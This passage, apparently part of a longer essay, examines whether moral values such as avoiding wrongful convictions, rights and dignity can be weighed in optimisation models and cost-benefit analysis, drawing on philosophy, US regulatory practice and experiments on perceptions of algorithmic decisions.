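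They also lose something if their rates are inconsistent. Suppose a government pays for laboratory checks that prevent one wrongful conviction for every £2 million, but rejects a scheme for recording police interviews that would prevent one for every £50,000. If the scheme could use the money, moving £2 million to it would prevent 40 wrongful convictions instead of one. Even an official who thinks no price for a wrongful conviction could be correct has reason to want fewer of them, and so to act as though there were a consistent price. This is a strong practical argument for using one scale, though it doesn't show what the price should be.

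Individuals can lose out in a similar way. The clarinettist might move to a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down, and then to a musical career slightly worse than her first. If neither kind of career is better than the other, each move seems justified, but she ends up worse off than when she started. Broome thinks this is irrational only if she endorses all her choices at once, not if she has changed her mind. Chang thinks she can create a new reason to stay in one career by committing herself to it. An organisation can do something similar by recording a decision and following it in later cases.

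The political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that officials could know in advance how much of one value they would trade for another. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator responsible for policy on inflation who lists every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, calculates how much of each is worth how much of every other, and looks for the policy that achieves the most in total. Lindblom thought that real administrators can't do this, and that they learn what weights they give to values only by choosing between policies that combine them in different proportions. The University of Utah's summary of the article, *"Muddling Through"?*, describes the choice of values and the analysis of policies as "closely intertwined". An official might have no idea how many jobs stable prices are worth in general, but could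 still choose between a policy that would bring inflation down to 2% and one that would bring it down to 4% and save 50,000 jobs.

If Lindblom is right, developers should not ask officials for a weight before the officials have seen what it does. A developer could instead show them a table of results like the benefits office's, let them choose a row, and derive the weight from their choice. Even then, the software would apply the same weight to thousands of cases until somebody changed it, whereas Lindblom's administrator can reconsider with each new policy.

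### Strict priority

Some people reject exchange rates because they think one value always comes first. Philosophers call this lexical or lexicographic priority, because words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter, and by their second only when the first letters match. Suppose each option provides an amount a of the more important value and an amount b of the other. Then (a, b) is better than (a′, b′) if a > a′, or if a = a′ and b > b′.

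No objective function can represent this order if a and b can be any real numbers, a result associated with a 1954 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu. To prove it, suppose a function u gives every better option a higher number. For each a, the option (a, 1) is better than (a, 0), so u(a, 1) is greater than u(a, 0). There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so we can choose a fraction q(a) between these two. Now take any larger amount a′. The option (a′, 0) is better than (a, 1), so u(a′, 0) is greater than u(a, 1), and therefore q(a′) is greater than q(a). Every real number would then have a different fraction. This is impossible because a sequence can list all the fractions, but no sequence can list all the real numbers, so u cannot exist.

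Optimisation models can still respect strict priority when the set of options is finite, because a modeller can always number the options from worst to best. If an office counts its privacy breaches and records its costs in whole pounds, and those costs never exceed £999,999, it can minimise 1,000,000 × breaches + cost. No saving is then large enough to justify one more breach. In the hiring example, a weight of 2 already produced the same selection as giving the gap strict priority.

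Such a number works only for the options it was designed for. If the fourth swap meant giving up 20 points next month, a firm with a weight of 2 would not make it, but a firm that gave the gap strict priority would. Very large weights also cause numerical problems. Chen and Hooker note that the weights needed to put the worst-off person first, the second worst-off next and so on differ so much in size that the calculations become unstable. A modeller can avoid this by optimising one value at a time.

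A better objection to strict priority is that few people want it. If the more important value can vary by tiny amounts, two options will almost never be exactly equal on it, so the other value will almost never matter. Chang gives the example of an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. It would be odd to say she has misjudged the value of human life.

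The philosopher John Rawls held, roughly, that a fair distribution makes the worst-off as well off as possible. Applied strictly to healthcare, this could require a hospital to spend its whole budget on a tiny improvement for one very ill patient. Hooker and H. P. Williams proposed a compromise in 2012, which gives priority to everyone whose utility is within an amount Δ of the lowest. For n people, where u_min is the lowest utility, the model maximises

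(n − 1)Δ + n × u_min + the sum of max(0, uᵢ − u_min − Δ) over all n people

This equals total utility if Δ is 0, but only the worst-off person matters if Δ is very large. Δ has the same unit as utility, so doctors can discuss it in terms such as years of life.

Suppose Δ is 5 years and three patients can expect to live for 3, 6 and 20 more years. The model gives this outcome a value of 31. Another year for the third patient raises the value to 32, while another year for the first raises it to 33. The model therefore counts a year for the sickest patient as much as two years for the healthiest, a rate that nobody chose directly. Another year for the second patient adds nothing, and shortening his life from 6 years to 3 would not lower the value. Chen and Hooker's sequence of calculations corrects this fault by also considering disadvantaged people who are not the very worst off.

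### Can an objective function include a prohibition?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick contrasted treating rights as goals with treating them as side constraints, which limit what each person may do to others. Suppose a riot will kill five innocent people unless the police frame one innocent man. If the goal is to have as few violations of rights as possible, the police should frame him, but if his right is a side constraint, they may not, even to protect the rights of others.

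A modeller can respect a side constraint by removing the forbidden option before optimising. The modeller can still calculate how many lives are lost as a result, here five, but the police may not break the constraint to save them. The constraint has to refer to what the police themselves do, because a limit on the number of violations in the whole city would reintroduce the goal that Nozick rejected.

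Some philosophers argue that one can "consequentialise" any moral theory by writing it as an instruction to bring about the best outcome, on a suitable ranking of outcomes. If a theory only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden ones, the simplest objective gives 1 to every permitted act and 0 to every forbidden one. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, describe an even more general function, which equals 1 for what actually happens and 0 for everything else. Whatever happens maximises this function, but nobody can use it to decide what to do. The objective for permitted acts has a similar weakness, because somebody has to sort the acts before calculating it.

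A more informative objective could give framing a man a very low value. But to match Nozick's view, each police officer's objective would have to give more weight to not framing anyone himself than to reducing the number of people others frame. Two officers would then rank the same outcomes differently, and no single objective for the department would represent them both. The formula could also give the right verdict but misrepresent the reason for it. A framed man would complain that the police had wronged him, not that they had chosen an outcome with a low value.

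Kloumann and Tygert would rather designers set boundaries and react quickly when something goes wrong, as legal systems do. Designers then don't need one objective that covers everything, but they still have to decide how certain they must be that an act would cross a boundary.

### Prohibitions under risk

Philosophers usually discuss prohibitions using cases in which everyone knows the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that the resulting principles are often hard to extend to uncertain cases. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) illustrates the problem with a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save them only by shooting him. The problem arises if you may shoot someone who is trying to kill them but must never shoot an innocent person, and you don't know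 whether the skier is causing the avalanche on purpose.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules for applying a prohibition when an act might violate it. The first forbids an act if there is any chance that it violates the prohibition. Courts could then never punish anyone, because they can never be certain of guilt. The second forbids an act only if the violation is certain, which would forbid almost nothing. The third forbids an act if the risk of violation exceeds a limit, such as 5%.

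The problem with a limit on risk is that it can permit two acts separately but forbid doing both. Suppose two independent acts each have a 3% chance of violating the prohibition. The chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, so a limit between 3% and 5.9% permits either act but not both. Huemer finds this paradoxical because if each act is right whether or not you do the other, it ought to be right to do both.

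Applying the limit to the whole series of acts would forbid nearly all criminal justice. After 23 such acts a violation is more likely than not, and any large court system is practically certain to punish some innocent people. If the limit covered only each person's own acts, a juror who had convicted someone before might need stronger evidence than another juror in the same case.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) answers that prohibitions protect individual people, so the limit on risk should apply to each person separately. If a welfare office accuses 1,000 people of fraud and each has a 3% chance of being innocent, about 30 of them will be innocent, but the office has kept within a 5% limit for each person. This is closer to how courts work, since they require strong evidence in each case but don't raise the standard as the number of trials grows.

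Huemer gives a counterexample to this kind of rule. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war in either of two ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids shooting the man but permits destroying a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk. A second limit on the expected number of victims would rule this out, but it would need a specified period or set of acts over which to count them.

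Huemer's own solution is to give a rights violation a large but finite weight W, and to count a probability p of a violation as p × W. Two acts that each carry a 3% risk then count together as about 0.06W, and the weight doesn't jump at 5%. A large enough benefit would therefore justify even an act that is certain to violate a right. Huemer accepts this, and thinks rights can still be so important that only extreme circumstances outweigh them.

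An organisation can keep an absolute rule by limiting it to what the organisation knows. A welfare office, for example, could always keep a promise never to accuse anyone it knows to be innocent. But the only way to be sure of never accusing an innocent person would be to stop accusing people altogether. If it kept making accusations, the office would still have to decide how large a risk of false accusation each claimant should bear.

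## Can dignity be weighed against other goods?

The best-known argument that dignity cannot be traded for other goods comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant held that a thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and a dignity if nothing can. A company that loses a skilled accountant can hire another who does the work just as well, because skill has a price. But the new accountant does not replace the old one as a person. Kant thought people have this worth because they can reason and set moral rules for themselves, and he concluded that we must never treat anyone merely as a means.

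### Which kinds of dignity can vary?

Philosophers call this worth intrinsic dignity. The word also has older meanings that depend on rank or behaviour. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) lists three: the conduct of someone who lives up to a high rank, good manners, and virtue. People can have more or less of any of these. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons discuss the dignity of an office. Judges earn respect partly by giving reasons, so a judge who relies on software she cannot explain may lose some of her standing as a judge, though none of her worth as a person.

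Intrinsic dignity cannot be a variable in an optimisation model, because it is the same whichever option the modeller chooses. Suppose an analyst comparing two plans for a hospital ward gives each of 1,000 patients a dignity of 100. The total is 100,000 under both plans, even if one leaves patients to wash in full view of visitors, so including it cannot change which plan is best. The totals would differ if more patients survived under one plan, but the analyst would then just be counting survivors. The sum would also make two people worth exactly twice as much as one, which is hard to reconcile with Kant's claim that a person has no equivalent.

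Rueda and colleagues point out that if nothing can reduce a person's intrinsic dignity, it is unclear how AI could threaten it. They suggest that people who speak of a violation probably mean that someone treated a person as if she had no dignity. Tamez and Symons conclude that intrinsic dignity has little bearing on the social effects of a technology, and that we should study social standing instead. That conclusion seems hasty, because a new technology can change how often organisations treat people as if they had no dignity, even though it cannot change the dignity itself.

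Humiliation, unlike intrinsic dignity, comes in degrees. The hospital could count how many patients have to wash in view of others, or ask them to rate their embarrassment from 0 to 10, and a model could try to reduce either number. But neither number would capture every failure of respect. *Is Automated Therapy Dignified?* (Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren, 2026) describes an example from the philosopher Suzy Killmister, in which someone shares naked pictures of a person with a cognitive impairment. The person pictured may not mind, so her rating would be 0, but most people would still think she had been wronged.

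### How did a government weigh it?

In January 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13563, which directed American agencies to quantify the costs and benefits of new regulations as accurately as possible. It also allowed them to consider values that are difficult or impossible to quantify, including human dignity, fairness and equity. Sunstein (2014), who ran the White House office that reviews regulations when Obama signed the order, says in *The Limits of Quantification* that the reference to human dignity was entirely new in this context. The law professor Posner, in *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, reads the order as implicitly allowing an agency to issue a rule that fails a formal cost-benefit test if the rule promotes dignity.

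Order 13563 appears to remain in force. President Trump revoked a 2023 order on regulatory review, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records. He also required agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for each new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026), but neither step repealed Order 13563. An agency can therefore still count dignity in favour of a rule, though new rules will be harder to issue.

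When agencies cannot put a figure on a benefit, they often use break-even analysis, which asks how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. If a rule costs C a year, has benefits worth B that the agency can express in money, and affects people N times a year, the remaining benefits must be worth at least

v = (C − B)/N

each time.

The best-known use of this method for dignity came four months before Obama's order, under an earlier order that already mentioned equity. The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability by Public Accommodations* set new standards for access to shops, restaurants and other businesses, including a requirement for more space around the toilet in single-user toilet rooms. Many wheelchair users move onto a toilet from the side, as therapists regularly teach, but the 1991 standards did not leave enough room for this. Someone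 who moved this way could visit a café and risk needing help in the toilet, bring a companion, or stay away.

The department's economists assumed that people with disabilities would save about five and a half minutes per use in rooms where the door opens outwards, and valued this time at just under $10 an hour. The requirement still cost more than the benefits they could price. The department then divided the shortfall by the number of times people with disabilities would use the newly accessible rooms.

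| | Door opens outwards | Door opens inwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cost minus priced benefits, per year | $32.6 million | $19.14 million |
| Uses per year | 677 million | 8.7 million |
| Break-even value per use | just under 5 cents | about $2.20 |

The cost was justified only if safety, independence and freedom from stigma and humiliation were worth at least these amounts to the person using the room. The department was confident that they were worth far more than 5 cents. It was less sure about $2.20, which it thought was roughly right and probably an underestimate. The $2.20 figure is higher mainly because far fewer people would benefit.

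The method worked well for the outward-opening doors because the threshold was so low that people could agree on the rule even if they disagreed about the value of avoiding humiliation. The department also did not have to rely on dignity alone, because the priced benefits of the full set of new standards exceeded the costs by $9.3 billion, even on the less favourable of its two main estimates.

Break-even analysis is less useful when the threshold is neither obviously low nor obviously high. Sunstein suggests looking for upper and lower bounds, or comparing the benefit with something that agencies have already valued. American agencies then valued preventing one death at about $9 million, a figure based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people will each pay $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they will pay $9 million to prevent one expected death.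 Sunstein thinks the figure might serve as an upper bound for harms less serious than death. But a bound of $9 million would not help an official decide whether sparing someone a humiliating search is worth $500 or $5,000. In such cases, Sunstein says, the analysis mainly shows what information is missing.

### Does the break-even figure measure dignity?

Bayefsky, in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, objects that the 5-cent figure does not isolate dignity. If a survey found that wheelchair users would pay $1 per visit for an accessible toilet, nobody could tell how much of the dollar was for avoiding humiliation and how much was for avoiding a fall. Bayefsky thinks this problem is worse for dignity than for many other things because dignity is closely tied to liberty and equality, whereas people who donate to save a park are plausibly showing what the park is worth to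 them.

The department only had to decide whether these benefits were together worth more than 5 cents, so it did not need to separate them. The objection is much stronger against anyone who reuses the figure elsewhere, such as a hospital that values avoiding humiliation at 5 cents. The figure also doesn't estimate what the benefits are worth. The threshold would have been higher if builders had charged more, even though using an inaccessible toilet would have been just as humiliating.

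Bayefsky's main objection would apply even to a perfect survey. She argues that pricing dignity gives it the wrong kind of value, whether the price is high or low, because valuing dignity properly partly means not thinking of it in terms of money. She accepts that an agency may compare dignity with a monetary cost and sometimes decide that the cost is too high. But if the agency has not priced dignity, it can recognise that the money saved is not equivalent to what it gave up. Philosophers call the loss that remains after such a choice a moral remainder.

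Writing down a price for dignity may make no practical difference, because an agency that refuses to spend $2.20 per visit leaves the same toilets inaccessible either way. Sunstein thinks officials cannot avoid assigning dignity some value, but he does not think the value must equal what people would pay. If wheelchair users would each pay $200 a year for independent access to toilets, the government should not necessarily charge them for it. Nor would $200 necessarily reflect how much access would improve their lives, since people with little money cannot offer much, however humiliating their situation is.

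Posner and Sunstein (2017) later argued in *Moral commitments in cost-benefit analysis* that agencies should also count what other members of the public would pay to see their moral values upheld, because people suffer a loss when others violate those values. They admit that this is not the main reason to protect moral values. If the public stopped caring about people with disabilities, it would pay less for accessible toilets, but inaccessible ones would be just as humiliating.

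Bayefsky recommends "qualitative specificity" instead of a price, which means describing exactly what is at stake for people's dignity in a particular setting and how serious it is. The department had done this when it described the choice facing someone who needs to move onto a toilet from the side. That description shows why five and a half minutes of saved time is a poor summary of the benefit. It can also help designers find a remedy, since the problem is having to ask for help with something very private, but it cannot show how much to spend. Bayefsky replies that a description is as precise as the subject allows, and that a price would only seem more precise.

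An organisation can use both methods. Suppose a delivery company ends 600 drivers' contracts a year by automatic email. If having a manager phone each driver instead would cost £30,000 and save £12,000 in disputes, the calls are worth making if each one brings at least £30 in other benefits. Directors who read a description of what it is like to receive the email may easily agree that a call is worth more than that. But the calculation treats the call as a benefit the company might buy for its drivers, whereas a driver might think the company owes him the call.

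### Does a serious decision need a person behind it?

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that people do have a claim of this kind when the stakes are high. The argument uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which means treating someone as a person whose standing we must take into account when deciding what to do. It differs from admiration, which people have to earn. For example, a judge must treat a thief as a person even if she does not admire him.

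Susienka applies this to decisions such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people before them, and Susienka thinks these include "bearing the moral weight" of the decision. This means endorsing it for this person, understanding what it will do to his life, and taking responsibility for it. A clerk who reads out a computer's sentence does not do this. In Susienka's view the computer can't either, because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability. The defendant therefore loses something even if a judge would have imposed the same sentence.

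Comparing the sentences would not reveal this loss, because they are identical. Greater accuracy would not remove it, and neither would sentencing everybody by computer, which would treat all defendants equally but deny them all recognition. If Susienka is right, recognition is something one person gives another, so it resists quantification in the same way as an apology.

The argument partly depends on what machines are like. Someone who thinks an AI system could understand and care about a defendant will reject the claim that it cannot bear moral weight. Susienka also replies that even if a machine could bear moral weight, people might still be wrong to give it that weight, because it does not have the obligations that doctors have to their patients or citizens have to one another.

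Susienka also worries about the people who hand decisions over to software. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence herself may start to ask whether the law is just. If software passes all the sentences, judges and citizens may lose the habit of asking. Susienka supports this prediction about how people will behave with arguments from political philosophy rather than evidence from courts that have used such software.

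### What if the human decision is worse?

Suppose judges wrongly detain 20 of every 1,000 defendants, and software would wrongly detain 10. If a court keeps its judges, all 1,000 defendants get a human decision, but ten more are wrongly detained, or one for every 100 decisions. Those ten could reasonably say that wrongful detention is an affront to their dignity too.

Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone from a group the courts have long mistreated might prefer it. Susienka therefore identifies a moral loss without showing that it always outweighs everything else. The court still has to compare recognition with accuracy, and the ratio of 1 to 100 describes the options without determining which one the court should choose.

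A defendant who spends six months in jail waiting for a judge may care more about getting out than about who makes the decision. Susienka acknowledges that governments have sometimes turned to AI because the alternative was a long wait, but warns that they then have less reason to hire and train people. This warning is a good reason to employ more judges, but it does not help someone in jail now. Courts could let defendants choose, and Susienka would not stop people from having an AI judge if they want one. But if the wait for a human judge is six months, choosing the AI judge shows little about what a defendant would want if both were available immediately.

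A human decision may also lack the recognition that Susienka values. A judge who decides 60 cases in a morning has about three minutes for each, and may not think about what a sentence will mean for the person receiving it. The fact that a human made the decision is therefore only a proxy for recognition. Susienka doubts that officials who check a computer's recommendations would often overrule it. But counting how often they do so would not show whether they take each case seriously. If the software is right 99% of the time, a careful judge and a careless one might both accept nearly all of its recommendations.

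In some settings, people may find it more dignified to deal with a machine than with a person. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren argue that automated therapy could help those who would feel ashamed to tell a person about their problems, and could shorten waiting times. This requires privacy that many products do not offer. They cite a study of 578 mental health apps, 44% of which shared personal health information with third parties. The example shows that human involvement does not always protect dignity. It is weaker evidence against Susienka, because a patient who chooses to talk to an app is in a different position from a defendant whom an app sends to prison.

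### Can a model treat someone as an individual?

Susienka also thinks people deserve a judgment about their own case instead of a report about others who resemble them in a few respects. She adds that we can learn nothing about any individual case from probability, which is too strong. A patient who learns that an operation kills 1 in 100 people has learned something relevant to her own decision. Human judges also rely on how people usually behave, for example when they believe a witness because he had no reason to lie.

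The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson has a more modest account of what it means to treat someone as an individual. He allows the use of statistics, but thinks we must give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped her own life, and must not belittle her ability to make her own choices. Suppose an employer knows that applicants from a certain town tend to leave within a year. If he rejects an applicant for this reason and ignores the ten years she spent in her last job, he has not treated her as an individual. A model that took her last job into account would come closer to treating her as one.

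Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue that people have a right to be considered as possible exceptions to a rule learned from data. They hold that the more harm a decision could cause, the more the decision-maker must do to tailor it to the person, and the more certain the decision-maker must be that the rule applies. Part of this is measurable, since the uncertainty of a model's prediction can often be estimated. But if the data omit the fact that makes someone an exception, the prediction about her may be wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

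*Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) proposes a method for dealing with missing facts. People first report what they consider relevant to their own case, and the developer gives the model every feature that at least a certain share of them reported. The developer then calculates each person's coverage, which is roughly the share of their reported features that the model uses. The organisation publishes the average coverage for each group, tells people how well the model represents them, and can pass those with low coverage to a human.

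Elstner and Potthast tested this on 400 invented people, who reported a median of 29 features each. No two people reported the same set. When at least 2% of the people (eight) had to report a feature for the model to use it, the model used nearly all the features common across the population but only 1 of the 300 peculiar to a few individuals. Average coverage was 93.5% in the largest of the four groups and 70.8% in the smallest.

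These numbers depend on how Elstner and Potthast generated the data, so they do not measure how well the method would represent real people. Rare features are lost for a more general reason. A model learns what a feature means from other people who have it, and if only one person in 400 does, the model has almost nothing to learn from. In this test, dropping the rare features did not clearly improve accuracy, which was 71.7% with the threshold and 68.8% without it, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 5 points.

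Coverage also weights every feature equally. If an applicant reports 29 facts and the model uses 28, coverage is almost 97%. But if the missing fact is that she was in hospital for most of the past year, the model's assessment of her could still be badly wrong. The method relies on people knowing what is relevant and being able to explain it, and Elstner and Potthast warn that some will be better at this than others. It also requires people to disclose more about themselves, which may threaten their dignity in another way.

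A language model does not need a fixed list of features, so it could read this applicant's account of her year in hospital and might then treat her as an individual in Eidelson's sense. Susienka would still say that nobody had given the applicant recognition respect. We can partly measure how much a decision takes account of someone's circumstances, and software may become better at this than a hurried official, but that would not settle whether a person must take responsibility for the decision.

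### Is dignity too vague to be useful?

Rueda and colleagues doubt that dignity is a helpful idea in these debates. The European Union's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it. People have appealed to dignity both to support and to oppose robots that care for the elderly. Rueda and colleagues complain that the word can work as a slogan that ends discussion. They argue that it often stands in for something clearer, such as equality, autonomy, avoiding harm, or keeping human contact in care. They would rather people used the most concrete argument available.

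This advice works well for the accessible toilets. The department could defend its rule by referring to safety, independence, equal access and humiliation, and it is hard to see what the word "dignity" would add. Some of these are also easier to measure than dignity. An official could count how many people fall or need help.

The advice also works for Susienka's argument, but it doesn't make measurement easier there. One could drop the word "dignity" and say that a defendant deserves a decision from someone who takes responsibility for it. This claim is more concrete and easier to argue about clearly. But it still describes a relation between two people, and a court could not show that this relation exists by measuring safety, equality or autonomy. The word's vagueness is therefore not the only reason dignity resists quantification.

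Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, reply that anyone who uses the word should avoid vagueness by specifying which kind of dignity they mean, and whether they are talking about what designers intend or what users experience. For example, a company might copy a feature that made customers in one country feel respected, but customers elsewhere might conclude that the company had not thought about them.

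They also object to replacing dignity with its components. They compare dignity to socioeconomic status, which income alone cannot represent because status also depends on education and occupation. Similarly, a system might give people plenty of choice but treat them unequally. This is a good argument against using one component to represent all of them. It is less effective against Rueda and colleagues, who could name every component that matters in a given case.

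Lamberton and colleagues point out that researchers already have surveys of whether people feel others respect their dignity, including one with only five questions. They recommend measuring this feeling separately from its likely causes, so that designers can see which causes matter in which setting. They also mention a data science team that uses a "Dignity Lens" in its daily work. That is evidence that engineers can apply the idea, but not that the people affected by their systems are treated better.

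They accept that respect for dignity may sometimes rank below efficiency or scientific discovery. This makes sense if dignity is an experience that a product can improve or worsen. A company might reasonably decide that a slightly more respectful form is not worth a two-month delay. Kant would not have accepted that a person's worth could rank below efficiency, and the surveys do not measure that worth. If a court replaced a brusque judge with a polite chatbot, defendants might report feeling more respected. Susienka could accept that survey result and still think the court had failed the defendants.

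## What do people judged by algorithms object to?

Susienka and Kant argue about what decision-makers owe the people they judge. Psychologists have asked people directly. In a typical experiment, participants read about a decision made by either a human or an algorithm, assigned at random, and rate how fair or respectful it was. In most of these experiments, people prefer the human, but their reasons are harder to identify. They might object to the machine itself, or to what gets lost when it turns their work into numbers. They might also want a way to argue back, or just be disappointed with the result. A better model could remove some of these objections but not others.

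### The algorithm or the numbers?

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports five experiments on personnel decisions. In the first, 199 online workers read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its staff. Some read that division managers chose the people, and others read that an algorithm did. The descriptions were otherwise identical. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average fairness rating was 4.92 for the managers and 4.21 for the algorithm. The algorithm was rated less fair for both promotions and layoffs.

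The gap, expressed as Cohen's d, was 0.50. This means the two average ratings differed by half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 64% chance that a random person who read about managers would give a higher rating than a random person who read about the algorithm. The chance would be 50% if the label made no difference.

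Newman and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call algorithmic reductionism. People expect an algorithm to keep only what numbers can express (quantification), and then to judge those numbers without the circumstances that explain them (decontextualisation). For example, they might expect it to count an employee's falling sales but miss the months she spent training two new colleagues. Consistent with this account, participants thought the algorithm paid as much attention as managers to factors like hours worked, but less to qualities like leadership and attitude. They even thought it considered more factors overall, about 7.5 compared with 6 for managers.

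The largest experiment tested the effects of algorithms and quantification separately. The researchers told 1,654 employees of a private university about a possible new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Either an algorithm or a human resources team would run it, and it would emphasise either quantities, such as hours worked, or qualities, such as leadership skills. Using an algorithm lowered the average fairness rating by 0.17 points (d = 0.11). Emphasising quantities lowered it by 0.28 points (d = 0.18), whether the algorithm or the human team was deciding. The employees therefore objected to quantification at least as much as to algorithms.

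Both effects are small. With a d of 0.11, a random employee who read about the team would give a higher rating than one who read about the algorithm only about 53% of the time. About one in six of the employees contacted took part, and the university never introduced the process. Average ratings were below the midpoint of the scale for both the algorithm and the team.

### Testing the explanation

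In another of the experiments, 197 students read about a performance review by a manager or an algorithm. The reviewer would study sales figures, other data and a video in which the employee explained her achievements and difficulties. The students rated the algorithm as less fair (3.87 against 4.35, d = 0.39). They also felt more strongly that it would reduce them to a number (d = 0.75) and that it would ignore context (d = 0.44).

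To find out whether these beliefs explained the gap in fairness, Newman and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates an effect along a chain of steps. Let a be how much the word "algorithm" increases the sense of being reduced to a number, b how much that sense increases the belief that context will be lost, and c how much that belief changes the fairness rating. Then

indirect effect = a × b × c

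The product is zero if any link in the chain is missing. Its confidence interval, a range of plausible values, ran from −0.35 to −0.11. This excludes zero, so the data supported the whole chain. The interval ran from −0.22 to 0.10, which includes zero, for a shorter chain in which the algorithm makes people think context is lost without first making them feel reduced to a number.

The weakness of this method is that only *a* comes from a randomised comparison. The researchers decided who read about an algorithm, but not who felt reduced to a number, so *b* and *c* are correlations. A student who disliked algorithms for other reasons might have rated the process as unfair and then agreed with any criticism of it. The university experiment is better evidence that quantification itself matters, because the researchers there randomised the emphasis on quantities.

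In the last experiment, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they thought could lead to job opportunities. Overall, they rated human and algorithmic evaluators about equally. Telling them exactly what the evaluator would look for made the human seem fairer (d = 0.46) but did not help the algorithm. The students apparently doubted that an algorithm could use even the right information well.

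Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues (2023) found a similar doubt in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*. In four studies, online workers imagined applying for a job. They considered screening by an algorithm less fair than screening by a human, whether the human worked alone or with an algorithm's help, even when the outcome was favourable. One likely reason is that they believed an algorithm would not recognise what was unique about them. This belief has some basis, since the model in Elstner and Potthast's test ignored nearly all the rarest features.

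People also care whether a human or an algorithm has the main say. Newman and colleagues asked 189 people about a company's annual bonuses. When an algorithm set the bonuses and staff could adjust them by up to 10%, people thought the process about as fair as using the algorithm alone. They thought it fairer if staff decided and could consult the algorithm. A company that lets managers make small corrections to a score should therefore not expect its employees to regard the decision as human.

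### Fewer mistakes or a right to appeal?

The objections described so far are mostly about information. If people want human involvement only because they expect software to miss something, they should want it less when the software makes few mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems' features varied at random, including whether they wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

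| Change to a system | Increase in its chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 points |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to look again | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

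The right of appeal gives the clearest test of whether people value safeguards only for correcting mistakes. If appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections, then among 100 qualified applicants they would rescue 5 people when the system wrongly rejects 10%, and 15 when it wrongly rejects 30%. If correcting mistakes were people's only reason for valuing appeals, they should value them far more in the worse system. The value they placed on appeals hardly changed, and the confidence interval for the change lay within 3 points of zero. Human involvement was valued at about 29 points at the two lower error rates and 24 at the highest, whereas the error-correction theory predicts a rise.

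Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake. The result is hard to explain if people want appeals only to correct mistakes. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that applicants may trust an appeal less when it belongs to a system that makes many mistakes, which could cancel out the greater need for one. Respondents may also have counted each system's advantages without working out how they interact, which would produce the same pattern whatever their reasons for wanting an appeal. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals in them took no time or effort.

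Wang and colleagues warn that the results are not exchange rates, so the first two rows of the table do not show that a human decision is worth 20 fewer wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. The results average over people with different preferences. One respondent might give up human involvement for a small gain in accuracy, while another would refuse however large the gain.

### What do welfare claimants want?

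Many surveys ask people to judge decisions they will never face. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, compared people who receive welfare with people who don't. They asked 987 Americans to choose between a public servant who would take eight weeks and an AI program that would be faster but wrongly reject more claims. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Those who answered for themselves would accept, on average, about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants' answers were about 6 points less favourable to the AI than other people's.

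A second survey, of 1,462 people in Britain, found nearly the same gap between claimants and non-claimants. Even when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, the average answer was 45, slightly in favour of the human. Some participants also learned that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences.

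This result is compatible with the finding that job seekers value appeals, because someone can want a right of appeal against a computer and still prefer a person to make the original decision. Wang and colleagues compared hiring systems with and without an appeal, whereas Dong and colleagues asked people to choose between a human and an AI.

People who did not receive welfare overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, by about 6 points out of 100 in the American survey and 4 in the British one, even though the British participants could earn money for accurate guesses. These differences are modest, but a survey of the general public would mostly record the views of people who will never claim welfare. To learn what claimants think, a city has to ask them, as Amsterdam did through its Participation Council.

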